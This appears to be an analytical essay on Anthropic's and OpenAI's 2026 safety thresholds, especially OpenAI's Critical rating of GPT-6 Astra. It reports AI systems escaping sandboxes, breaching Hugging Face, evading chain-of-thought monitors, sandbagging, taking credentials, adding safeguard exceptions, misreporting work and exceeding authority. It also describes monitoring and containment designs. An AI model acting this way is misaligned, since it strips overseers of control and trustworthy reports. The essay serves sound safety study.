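In its system cards, Anthropic calls the new policy's two weapons thresholds CB-1 and CB-2. CB-1 covers known chemical and biological weapons, and CB-2 covers novel ones. CB-1 continues the old CBRN-3 threshold but leaves out radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic rewrote the definition of CB-2 in version 3.3 of the policy, which took effect on 26 May 2026, and kept the new wording in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

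| | CB-2 in February | CB-2 since May |
|---|---|---|
| What the model does | "Significantly help" threat actors | "Functionally substitute" for the scarce expertise that is now the main barrier |
| Who uses it | For example, a moderately resourced team with expert backing | A well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes |
| How much of the task | Making or obtaining a weapon and deploying it | The whole process from design to release, which would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists |
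| Scale of harm | Far beyond past catastrophes such as COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
| Comparison | None stated | A world with only the best AI models of 2023 |

The threshold no longer requires a weapon far worse than COVID-19, which makes it easier to reach. However, substantial help from the model is no longer enough to meet it, because the model must now take the place of a person the team would otherwise have to recruit.

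Two weeks later, Anthropic published a joint system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. In it, Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but judged that it did not cross the CB-2 threshold. It called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and wrote that, without safeguards, the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

Under the May definition, both statements can be true. A model might provide significant uplift by finding obscure research and correcting protocols, saving a skilled team months of work, yet not substitute for the leading specialist the team still needs for the hardest steps.

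The statements are harder to reconcile under the February definition. Significant help to well-resourced actors meets its first two parts, because the definition mentioned a "moderately resourced" team only as an example. Anthropic could then have kept Mythos 5 below CB-2 only by arguing that the model would not help anyone make a weapon far worse than COVID-19. It may have had good evidence for that, but the sentence about uplift does not mention the scale of the harm.

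One reported result raises doubts even under the stricter wording. According to jc-aiwiki's *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5*, an unofficial summary of the card, teams of generalist biologists using Mythos 5 outperformed teams of specialists in a paper-based tabletop study. If the summary is right, the model made up for missing expertise, at least in planning. Anthropic could reasonably answer that the specialists were not among the few hundred best in the world, or that a paper exercise leaves out the laboratory work. But those answers mean that the finding rested on experts' judgement of what the model still lacked.

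Anthropic said it changed the definition "to better track the threat model of concern". Testing a frontier model takes time, so Anthropic probably had some results for Mythos 5 by 26 May. Outsiders cannot tell whether those results influenced the new wording, or whether Anthropic would have found that the model crossed the old threshold.

A finding that Mythos 5 had crossed CB-2 would have changed relatively little. At that level, Anthropic plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses of the model, identify the most worrying routes to a weapon, and share policy advice with governments. It also recommends that the industry adopt security at roughly the fourth of RAND's five levels, but does not commit to doing so itself. Version 2.2 would have called for ASL-4 protections at the comparable threshold. The February rewrite therefore reduced what Anthropic had to do if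 a model crossed the higher weapons threshold, while the May change mainly affected whether Anthropic had to say that a model had crossed it.

### A moving definition of accelerated research

In the same card, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was well below the level of the company's engineers at AI research and that its capabilities were on the expected trendline. According to the jc-aiwiki summary, the model's overall capability score of 161.29 was the highest yet measured but did not rise above the long-run trend. External testing by METR, the non-profit that had also tested GPT-5, was consistent with Anthropic's conclusion.

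Anthropic kept revising the threshold. Version 3.0 defined it as two years of progress in one year, but didn't make clear whether that meant doubling the improvement in AI systems or doubling the productivity of researchers. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant the improvement in AI systems, which is harder to double because twice the research effort does not necessarily produce twice the progress.

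In version 3.4, from 8 July, Anthropic set out two ways to meet the threshold. Its models could become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or AI progress could accelerate dramatically. For the second, three things must hold:

- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. The rate must also be twice the fastest it has seen, over at least three generations of models, without such help.
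- It is plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.
- Further acceleration seems likely if the trend continues.

In Anthropic's example of the first condition, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, so effective scale grows ninefold. Doubling that rate would fit two such years into one, so effective scale would grow nine times nine, or 81-fold.

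Under the July text, a model also does not meet the threshold if AI tools only offset a slowdown in progress from other sources, keeping the overall rate constant, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Anthropic reasons that the trend might then continue. This exclusion makes sense for a threshold meant to detect runaway acceleration, but a company in that position would depend heavily on AI systems for its research, and those systems would have many opportunities for sabotage. The separate sabotage threshold has to cover that risk.

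Anthropic assessed some new models by comparing them with earlier ones. When it released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July, Anthropic found the model no more capable overall than Fable 5, its most capable general-access model. It had already judged that Fable 5 posed very low alignment risk. Such a comparison is adequate for a weaker model, as long as the assessment of the stronger one was sound.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, sets out a longer argument about misalignment, centred on Mythos 5 and an unnamed "Model 2". It first argues that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It then argues that Anthropic is unlikely to have missed severe misalignment, and that monitoring, sandboxes and code review would probably stop serious harm. The report lists among its limitations that the models may be better at acting covertly, or more aware of being tested, than Anthropic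 believes. Either error would weaken the first argument.

Anthropic also had Claude review the risk assessment. The company warns in its policy that AI systems may come to do much of the analysis behind such assessments, and that the evidence will then need very careful checking. Claude's review may find mistakes, but it cannot replace independent outside review.

### November 2026: Anthropic says it has met the threshold

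By the autumn, Anthropic's estimates were approaching the limit. Mowshowitz (thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*) reports that Anthropic estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times in the Claude Opus 5.5 system card, published in September, and about 1.7 times in a card for a Haiku model. Adding more recent internal models raised the estimate to about 1.9.

Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had to describe its risks to investors. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch report, Anthropic said in an amended prospectus that it might soon meet the threshold but had not yet identified any current model as having done so. The company also admitted that it had not always recognised a significant acceleration immediately and might miss one in future.

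On 5 November, METR published an investigation of the speed of progress inside Anthropic. The company gave METR internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, and let it interview researchers. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. It concluded that AI doing AI research probably caused most of the acceleration. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so the result is unlikely to reflect what they already believed.

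METR's central estimate closely matches Anthropic's definition, although much of its range is below a doubling. METR also found no clear bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, which is relevant to the third condition. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, concluded from the report and the policy that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

The result is harder to reconcile with the June card, in which Anthropic placed Mythos 5 on the expected trendline. Unreleased models may explain part of the difference. According to Mowshowitz, someone who looks only at released models can argue that there was a single jump at Mythos and no other change in the rate, but the internal models rule that out.

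Readers of the public version cannot fully check METR's work. Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, and METR said the public version also lacked some of the findings most important to its conclusions about risk. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted this objection in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and might show competitors how to go faster. He wrote that he agreed with many of METR's conclusions, though he thought it hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. He distinguished the investigation from the embedded outside evaluators that Anthropic had promised in September.

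Five days after METR's report, Anthropic amended its prospectus again. Zinner (2026), *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the company as having determined "that we have met this threshold", based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before the amendment, Anthropic had written that it did not think that model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner argues that both statements can be true, because the card concerns one model and the prospectus concerns the direction of Anthropic's research. The policy supports this argument, because Anthropic can meet the threshold by expecting a doubling as well as by observing one.

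Anthropic must obtain a full outside review only if a significantly redacted Risk Report covers a highly capable model. If the company has met the threshold but no existing model has, it could argue that it does not yet need this review. The Trust can still request one, and Anthropic's plans for this threshold also include outside review of its Risk Reports. The duty to delay when Anthropic has a clear lead is broader, because it also covers a highly capable model that the company "will imminently develop".

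The policy's other measures for this threshold have no deadline tied to a step such as training or release. They include ambitious security research, comprehensive monitoring of AI development inside the company and better red-teaming. Anthropic had met its red-teaming goal in October, before it declared the crossing. It had reported the launch of the security projects in April, but the plan is to complete them, not only to launch them. Because Anthropic did not say which step these measures must precede, outsiders cannot show that it completed them too late.

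The announcement drew criticism as the company prepared to list its shares. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that Anthropic had activated part of its policy just before the listing. The article also covered an 18 November statement from the Future of Life Institute in which prominent signatories condemned Anthropic's pursuit of AI that can build itself. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, accused the company of warning the public about such systems while presenting them to investors as a competitive advantage.

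On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The policy requires a delay only if Anthropic has a clear lead or if all its relevant competitors have strong protections. Otherwise the pause is voluntary, and Anthropic had stated explicitly in April that it remained free to pause. Pausing general release does not by itself stop Anthropic from using new models in its own research, the use that the AI research threshold concerns.

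## August and September 2026: GPT-6 Astra reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold

On 7 August 2026, seventeen days after it disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capabilities in Astra, a model it was still developing. On 1 September it said that Astra had reached the threshold, making it the first model OpenAI had rated Critical. Two days later it released the model as GPT-6 Astra.

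Critical is the only level at which version 2 of the Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to stop developing a model, and Astra was the first model to which that requirement applied.

### The definition and two clauses

A model can reach Critical in cybersecurity in either of two ways:

- With the help of tools but no human guidance, it can find and develop working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" for many critical systems that are both hardened and in real use. A zero-day exploit is an attack on a flaw that the software's maintainers don't yet know about.
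- Given only a high-level goal, it can devise a new strategy for attacking a hardened target and carry out the whole attack.

OpenAI feared that one person with such a model could cause a catastrophe by hacking military or industrial systems, or OpenAI's own infrastructure. In the same table, it said it would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls "that would meet a Critical standard". The main text adds that the safeguards must sufficiently minimise the risk during development, whatever OpenAI's plans for release, so OpenAI has to meet the standard as well as write it.

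The appendix to OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework gives examples of safeguards and a list of security controls for the High level, but none for the Critical level. OpenAI said that it had no Critical models and expected to "further update this Preparedness Framework before reaching such a level".

The two passages are consistent. An update made before any model reached Critical could supply the missing standard, so OpenAI would not need to halt. If a model reached Critical first, OpenAI would stop development until it had set that standard.

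### Four weeks from finding to release

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| After the July attack | Paused research runs in which frontier models could execute code or reach the internet, then let them resume case by case. It also paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. |
| Night of 6 August | Concluded that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical |
| 7 August | Disclosed the finding, and paused Astra work that did not yet meet stricter security controls |
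| 18 August | Said that its largest planned training run and many Astra workloads were still on hold, and that it would revise the framework |
| 28 August | Restarted the large training run |
| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Released GPT-6 Astra with a system card |

The pauses applied to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successful attempts at tasks. OpenAI's 7 August announcement, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), mentions no general stop to this training. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported the same day that the company would "slow down development on Astra" until it had the right safeguards.

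The two-week pause came after the Hugging Face incident and was meant to harden OpenAI's training systems, according to the company's 1 September post, *Path to Astra* (2026). It is easy to mistake for a response to the Critical finding because OpenAI first described it on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Neither post dates the pause, but if it began when OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July, it ended around 4 August, before the company had reached that finding.

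Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that smaller training runs, evaluations, other research, and product work continued during the pause. She also wrote that OpenAI had never before paused any AI development over safety.

### The evidence that Astra was Critical

OpenAI had rated ChatGPT agent, GPT-5 and GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it could not rule out that they had reached that level. It said that Astra did meet the Critical threshold.

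Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write attacks for known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen these flaws in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws, made public more recently, in the widely used JavaScript engine V8. Astra succeeded much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and wrote far less text. In the process, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. OpenAI said it was disclosing them to the maintainers.

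Experts also set Astra to work on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In both, it found previously unknown flaws and combined them into working attacks. Astra scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, the difficult test that OpenAI's agents had been taking in July, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*.

This is much stronger evidence than OpenAI had for any of its High ratings, because the model did the kind of thing the threshold describes. It still doesn't meet the whole definition. OpenAI named two kinds of hardened system, where the definition says "many", and did not show that the exploits covered all severity levels. Its plain-language version of the finding omits "of all severity levels" and replaces "critical systems" with "well-protected systems". OpenAI also did not say which of the two conditions Astra had met, though its wording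 follows the first.

OpenAI may therefore have applied its definition loosely. If so, it erred on the side of caution, and the inference is reasonable because a model that can break a hardened browser and operating system can probably break many other systems.

### Safeguards against misuse

In OpenAI's tests with cybersecurity jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The gap probably overstates the improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that in a similar set of tests, attacker models wrote the prompts specifically to defeat earlier GPT models, so low scores for those models were expected. OpenAI took half the prompts in that set from an attacker it had not used in training, which makes Astra's high scores there more convincing.

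In addition to Astra's refusals, OpenAI uses classifiers to check conversations for cyber abuse, and it has extended its monitoring of high-risk users to look across several conversations. Astra refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers risky.

The model also has to resist prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or file so that an agent will carry them out. The security company Gray Swan tried 1,810 such attacks. With up to 15 attempts at each scenario, an attacker had an estimated 8.5% chance of success against Astra, compared with 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

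OpenAI's most important safeguard against misuse may have been withholding the dangerous abilities from most users. At launch, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work. Defenders were to get wider access later through a programme called Daybreak. The limits also hindered the people OpenAI most wanted to help. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* notes that they would stop agencies and businesses from doing some legitimate work on their own vulnerabilities.

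### Safeguards against the model itself

In February OpenAI had argued that a model with High cybersecurity skills needed misalignment safeguards only if it could also act alone for long periods. That claim was disputed, but the dispute did not affect Astra. OpenAI wrote in the system card that the framework required safeguards "even for internal deployment" because of Astra's cyber capabilities and its ability to act autonomously.

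OpenAI encrypted the saved copies of Astra and isolated the environments where the model ran code. Astra also had to pass alignment tests before OpenAI's staff could use it, and their access was restricted at first.

The largest change was in monitoring. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that nobody had been monitoring the model that escaped in July because the company had underestimated it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI had until then monitored only the work it considered riskiest, but from 7 August it monitored every use of Astra that involved tools.

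The new system first uses simple detectors to examine the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) it produces. Anything suspicious goes to more powerful automated investigators, which read the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert is among the most serious, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI estimates that the system needs roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors.

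OpenAI later replayed the July attack through the new system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they had breached Hugging Face. That is a good result, but OpenAI already knew about the attack when it designed the system. A fresh case followed in September, when the new isolation failed to keep a model in training off the live internet. The new detection flagged it within 15 minutes.

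OpenAI also tested how Astra behaves when it would have to break a rule to complete its task. It ran these tests without the released product's safeguards.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round a second model that had blocked an action | 5% | 0% |
| Worked around a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked nearby infrastructure during a nearly impossible hacking task | 55.4% | 0% |
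| Caused harm such as an unauthorised purchase or data leak in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Serious misalignment flags in 54,218 simulated coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff | 73 | 34 |

OpenAI designed the third test after the Hugging Face incident. The test placed a tempting but forbidden target, called a honeypot, beside the hardest ExploitGym problems. Astra never attacked the honeypot and solved 1.3% of the problems legitimately. OpenAI says it did not build similar honeypots for training, though it did penalise cheating in other tasks.

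The last two rows are better guides to ordinary use, and they show that Astra still misbehaved. In one simulated coding task, it added an exception to a safeguard that limited which code could go into production, then tried to deploy under that exception. In another, it took a service's secret credential without asking and used it to read messages. It searched for credentials more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did.

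On 9 September, six days after the release, OpenAI added several caveats to the card. One was that seeing no failures in these tests does not establish that Astra will respect every restriction elsewhere.

### Reasoning that is harder to monitor

OpenAI's monitors rely heavily on a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it acts. In its *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release, OpenAI admitted that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When OpenAI told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks undetected.

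Astra can also do more without written reasoning. The system card cites UK AI Security Institute work suggesting that the length of task a model can complete this way may have grown about tenfold. OpenAI does not offer the model in that mode. OpenAI was still investigating why Astra's control over its written reasoning had increased, and was fairly confident that it had not put significant direct pressure on the reasoning in training.

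Some findings were reassuring. OpenAI saw no sign that Astra hides one line of reasoning inside an unrelated one. Even if it did, monitors that check only actions should catch many highly destructive acts. Astra evaded monitoring mostly when OpenAI told it to.

But these results weaken the safeguards that OpenAI had spent weeks building, since the company was now relying on monitoring both to guard its research and to protect the public. OpenAI responded that good alignment is the main protection and monitoring is an extra layer. The decision to release Astra therefore depends on the alignment tests, and a model may behave better when it knows it is being tested. In the simulated coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI excluded every case where either model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57%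 fewer serious flags than Sol. This result is reassuring only if Astra writes down its suspicions, and its reasoning had become a less reliable record.

OpenAI wrote that if later models declined in the same way, it would probably soon have "significantly reduced confidence" in its ability to detect many kinds of misbehaviour.

### What outside testers found

On 7 August OpenAI promised that government agencies and selected AI safety organisations would test Astra's capabilities. Two outside bodies contributed alignment results to the system card.

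The UK AI Security Institute tested whether Astra would attack software projects outside the hacking challenge it was given. The challenges were simulated ones that Astra had repeatedly failed to solve, and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside projects in 60 of 499 runs (about 12%), but in only 2 of 500 when the instructions explicitly ruled out using the internet. All the targets were simulated, so nobody was harmed.

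A clear instruction therefore made a large difference, but Astra's reasoning usually identified the problem without one. In a subset of runs selected as more likely to go wrong, its reasoning always considered the limits of the task, yet Astra often exceeded them. It asked the user for permission in 81% of cases, and in 27% it went ahead after only automated replies.

Astra also often suspected that the environment was fake. If it attacked only when it had correctly recognised a simulation, the results are weaker evidence about how it would act on real systems. The institute could not yet tell whether this was the case and was running further experiments. It noted that in real incidents, other companies' models had taken forbidden actions after wrongly describing parts of their environment as simulated.

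The institute found no case of Astra sabotaging AI safety research unprompted. Apollo Research had three days to test Astra for deception, including two with a version whose reasoning it could read. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But at Astra's highest reasoning setting, about half the samples included a statement that it was being evaluated. Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence of good or bad alignment, because Astra was so often aware of being evaluated and the testing period was so short.

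OpenAI had the outside results in the card before it released the model to the public, so those results could in principle have changed the decision to release it. They could have changed the earlier decision to restart large-scale training only if OpenAI had them by 28 August, and the card gives no dates for them.

OpenAI's internal review is less clear than for earlier models. For ChatGPT agent, GPT-5 and GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI had reported that its Safety Advisory Group (SAG) found the safeguards sufficient. *Path to Astra* says only that "we believe" they were, without naming the SAG. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026), from 18 November, says that the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the group, which is weaker than the framework's wording. The Financial Times had also reported that in July OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks.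 According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained.

### Was it a halt?

OpenAI paused the Astra work that did not meet its new security requirements and let the rest continue, so it did not "halt further development" in the ordinary sense. Astra was publicly available four weeks after the first finding.

The best defence of OpenAI is that the end of the clause allows development to resume once OpenAI has specified a standard. On 7 August it listed isolated test environments, restricted network and tool access, stronger protection and encryption of the weights, and additional monitoring. If that list was the Critical standard, the halt ended on the day it was due to begin, and pausing only non-compliant work would be the right way to enforce the standard.

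A total stop might also have defeated its purpose, because teaching a model to refuse attacks and respect limits is itself development, as is much of the testing of whether it has learned to. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work into the new environments first. It accepted delays, gave up computing power to monitoring, and held back its largest training run. It also chose to announce the problem the day after finding it.

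The case against OpenAI begins with its own account of 18 August, eleven days after it published the list. The company said it had "defined and started implementing" stronger security requirements by then, but many workloads still did not meet them. It never called those requirements a Critical standard. Forlini read the framework as committing OpenAI to pause development once a model reached the threshold, as many readers would.

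It is also unclear when the clause took effect, and either date is a problem for OpenAI. If it applied from 6 August, OpenAI responded with only a partial pause. If it applied only from the formal rating on 1 September, OpenAI did not halt, because it had restarted the large run four days earlier. OpenAI could defend the later date by arguing that "cannot rule out" is not the same as reaching a threshold. But it had applied the High safeguards three times since July 2025 because it could not rule out High capability, and on 7 August it presented its new measures as a consequence of the framework.

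The critics' reading of the text is better, but OpenAI's conduct may still have served the clause's purpose of keeping anyone from developing a Critical model without adequate protection. That depends on how good the new requirements were, and outsiders have only summaries of them.

### The standard and the missing update

The table sets the framework's other demands beside what happened.

| What the framework says about Critical models | What OpenAI did | Judgement |
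|---|---|---|
| OpenAI must specify a standard | Summarised new security and monitoring rules in its posts | It may have had a standard internally, but published none under that name |
| Safeguards must be sufficient during development | Applied the strictest rules to Astra from 7 August | Late for earlier training; on time for later work, by OpenAI's account |
| OpenAI expects to update the framework first | Announced a revision on 18 August | Not done before the model arrived |
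| Safeguards must be sufficient before release | Had misuse and misalignment safeguards running at launch | On time; sufficient in OpenAI's own judgement |

The framework uses the word "specified", not "published", so OpenAI can argue that an internal document was enough. But OpenAI published its High standard in an appendix and expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, so the framework's next version was the natural place for a Critical standard.

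The public record shows no such version by the day of the release, or by 18 November. In August, OpenAI said that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting its rules because models were approaching or reaching thresholds that mostly dated from 2023. By November, the company was describing new procedures, including safety cases and a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and from there to the public. These may amount to a stronger policy than the old one, but OpenAI was applying them before it had published a new text that outsiders could compare them with.

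"We expect" is a forecast, not a promise, so OpenAI would not break its word if the forecast turned out wrong. Elsewhere in the framework, OpenAI writes that it "will" do something or that it "requires" something. OpenAI also promises to review the framework at least once a year, but says only that it will "potentially update" the text.

Because that phrase is weak, the halt clause matters more. OpenAI could leave the Critical standard blank in 2025 without much risk because it would either write the standard in time or halt. It did not write the standard in time, and if a partial pause counts as halting, the framework placed no fixed requirement on a Critical model.

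The judgement that safeguards are "sufficient" doesn't specify what the Critical threshold required. In 2025, the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected that "sufficiently minimize the risk" sounds like the right test for any level of danger, and so tells readers almost nothing about what a particular level requires. OpenAI cleared Astra in nearly the same words it had used for its High models. Its posts show that it did more for Astra, but not how much more the higher threshold required.

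By this time the halt clause was also absent from the document OpenAI offers as proof of compliance with California's SB 53. That document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, summarises the company's safety policy for European regulators as well. Its highest cybersecurity tier repeats the Critical definition almost word for word, but neither the tiers nor the rules on mitigations contain a halt clause. OpenAI may continue developing a model if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. Anyone accusing OpenAI of failing to halt would therefore have had a weaker claim under SB 53 than the Midas Project had in February, when it could point to a specific safeguard in a table.

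### Had an earlier model already reached Critical?

Some critics thought OpenAI had reached the Critical threshold weeks before it assessed Astra. In Nolan's report of 25 July, Nathan Calvin of Encode said it looked "awfully like" the unreleased model in the July attack had met the Critical criteria. He asked whether OpenAI disputed that, and whether it would have Critical-standard safeguards in place before going further. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project thought a plain reading of the definition put the attacking models over the threshold. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if the attack didn't count, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

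OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the rating. On 7 August it wrote that it had assessed earlier models, "including GPT-5.6-Sol", as High, and that Astra had not taken part in the attack. It did not mention the unreleased model separately. On 1 September it called Astra the first model it was "designating" as Critical, which describes OpenAI's decision but leaves open what the earlier model could do.

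The claim is hard to prove under the first condition. The agents found and used at least one zero-day flaw, but the definition requires exploits of all severity levels in many critical systems. Johnston acknowledged that the attack might not have included the most severe kind of exploit, such as one that gives deep control of an operating system. OpenAI has stronger evidence on this point for Astra.

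The critics have a stronger case under the second condition, which sets no minimum severity or number of systems. The agents had attacked a company for days without human direction, and nobody had told them to target it. It is less clear that their strategy was new or that their targets were "hardened". The definition also describes what "a model" can do, whereas hundreds of agents worked together in this attack, but this objection is weak because an attacker could also run many copies.

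What happened in July resembles the examples in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* for both the top tier and the one below, so the examples don't settle which tier applies. For the top tier, OpenAI lists finding and exploiting unknown vulnerabilities autonomously, directing a campaign, and sustaining an operation without human intervention. For the tier below, it lists technical novelty in exploiting vulnerabilities and long or aggressive campaigns toward a goal.

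OpenAI may be right that the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the attack, but those safeguards don't affect the rating, because the framework requires OpenAI to measure capability with a version of the model that almost never refuses. Pachocki's explanation for the lack of monitoring is more relevant. If the company had underestimated what the unreleased model could do, its rating of that model, whatever it was, was probably based on the same mistaken estimate.

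The published evidence makes it plausible that the unreleased model crossed the Critical threshold without OpenAI recognising it, but does not prove it. OpenAI could largely settle the question by publishing that model's results on the tests it later gave Astra. If the critics are right, OpenAI's duty to halt arose in July, and it came closer to fulfilling that duty then than in August, because immediately after the attack it stopped all research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools to reach the internet.

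## September to November 2026: a withheld release and embedded outside assessors

On 28 September 2026, less than four weeks after it released GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it would not launch the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October as planned. OpenAI withheld it because of how the model behaved, whereas safety frameworks mostly concern what a model can do.

### Why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had intended the model for ChatGPT and its coding product Codex, where it would handle more complex tasks with less human help. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes misreported what it had done, and it tended to exceed its authority without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't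 quite meet the bar" on either point.

Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had also become less prone to "laziness", or giving up before finishing a task. The two changes may be connected, since a model that pushes through more obstacles will also push through some that are meant to stop it. Jain told the Journal that the balance was hard to find. OpenAI planned to investigate the cause and keep refining the underlying model.

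OpenAI's public explanation came largely through Jain's interview. Neither Rai nor Digital Trends reports a score, a pass mark or the name of the body that made the decision. OpenAI had published figures for similar behaviour in GPT-6 Astra, and comparable figures for GPT-6.1 would show how much worse the behaviour was in the newer model.

Nothing in the explanation suggests that a capability threshold stopped the release. OpenAI had already rated GPT-6 Astra Critical in cybersecurity and released it. The framework has no level above Critical, so greater hacking skill in the next model would not have triggered a new duty.

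The framework could have led to the same decision. It requires sufficient safeguards before a Critical model is released, and OpenAI had called good alignment the main protection for GPT-6 Astra. If GPT-6.1 was less reliable than its predecessor, the same protections might not have been enough. But Jain spoke of a bar for safety and alignment, and version 2 of the framework sets no pass mark for honesty or for staying within a task.

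OpenAI can therefore move that bar without amending its framework, and outsiders cannot tell whether a later model has cleared it. A framework based on capability also gives a developer no reason to withhold a weaker model that lies about its work. Once every new flagship is above the top threshold, the developer can no longer use that threshold to decide which to release.

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gave OpenAI credit but objected that a private company should not decide whether a potentially dangerous product reaches the public. The objection would apply equally if OpenAI had released the model. An agent that misreports its work is also a poor product, so withholding it is limited evidence of what OpenAI would do with an unsafe model that its customers would like.

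### The eleven-day training halt

OpenAI cancelled the launch during a halt in training. On 20 September, a research model in training had exploited a configuration mistake in DNS, the system that turns website names into network addresses, to contact an outside chatbot. A human responder began reviewing the monitoring system's alert within three minutes, while the run was still under way, according to Business Today. OpenAI stopped the run, then paused training, evaluation and tool use for all its most capable models.

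The halt lasted 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on OpenAI's later account. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, a Russian report, dates the restart to 1 October and says OpenAI had disconnected the models from the internet.

That disconnection is the clearest known condition for restarting. In November OpenAI wrote that frontier training should have no live internet access, given the current state of alignment, monitoring and internet security. It now runs models in restricted sandboxes inside virtual machines, and further barriers cut off the whole computing cluster. Teams of its strongest models keep trying to reach the internet or to contact agents they should be isolated from.

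A containment failure caused this halt, not a new finding about capability. The halt was still closer than the August pauses to what the framework requires for a Critical model, because OpenAI stopped its most capable models as a group. In August it had stopped only the Astra work that did not meet its new controls.

OpenAI later said that the pause had hurt its competitive position. Anthropic delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks and said the decision was unrelated to any security incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek article that relays TechCrunch's reporting.

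### Safety cases and stage reviews

Three days before training resumed, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which says the company should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a full safety case like those used in aviation or nuclear power, but OpenAI called that an "aspirational north star" because models become complex in new ways at each level of capability. The guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of misalignment incidents.

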